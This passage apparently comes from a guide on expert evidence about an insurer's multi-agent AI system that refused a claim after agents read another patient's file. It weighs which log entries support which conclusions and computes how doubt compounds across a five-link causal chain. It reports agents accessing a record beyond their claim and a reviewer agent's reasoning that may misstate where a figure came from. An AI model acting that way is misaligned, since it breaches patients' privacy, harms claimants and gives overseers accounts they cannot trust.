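| "The log shows that M reached the retriever and the policy reviewer." | "No other patient's file reached them." | Entries may be missing from the log |
| "The letter gives three weeks and cites a note that gives eight." | "The agents misread the note." | The figure probably came from M |
| "The system refused 18 times in 20 with M and 4 times in 20 without it." | "Without M, the insurer would certainly have paid." | The system sometimes refused without M |
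| "The reviewer's written reasoning attributes the figure to the clinic" (if the insurer logged it) | "The reviewer got the figure from the clinic." | The reasoning is only the agent's own account |
| "Either M or S could have supplied the figure to the reviewer." | "The reviewer took it from M and not from S." | Nobody has tested the model's internal processing |
| "The software let agents on one claim read a record from another." | "The insurer was negligent." | That depends on what people knew and did, and the court decides it |

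The insurer's expert has to be just as careful. Even if the log contains no instruction to use other patients' files, someone at the insurer may still have given one.

### How doubt accumulates

The conclusion that M caused the refusal depends on all five links in the expert's file. Suppose each link is 95% likely to be right and they are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another no more or less likely. The chance that all five are right is:

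0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

So five links that each look almost certain leave a 23% chance that at least one is wrong. A chain of 14 such links would be more likely than not to contain an error.

In practice, the links aren't independent. The first three all depend on the insurer's log, so if someone rewrote the log, all three could be wrong. If those three were always right or wrong together, they would count as one link, and the chance that the whole chain is right would be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. In general, a chain of five links at 95% each has between a 75% chance of being right, if no two links are ever wrong together, and a 95% chance, if all five are always wrong together.

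Dependence has the opposite effect when a lawyer uses several records to confirm the same fact. If two independent records are each wrong 5% of the time, both will be wrong 0.25% of the time. If one program wrote both, a single fault could make both wrong, and they could both be wrong as much as 5% of the time.

The chain also has to be combined with the replay result. If all five links hold, at least about 78% of the refusals with M would not have happened without it. Multiplying this by the chain's probability of 0.77 gives about 60%, which is still more likely than not, but by a much smaller margin. It would fall far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal case. The 60% is a minimum, because M could have caused the refusal even if one of the expert's links is wrong.

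Nobody has measured the 95% figure for any of these links, so the expert should offer the calculation only as an illustration. It can still show where more evidence would help. For example, if the provider's own copy of the traffic raised the figure for each of the first three links to 99%, the chance that all five are right would rise from 77% to about 88%.
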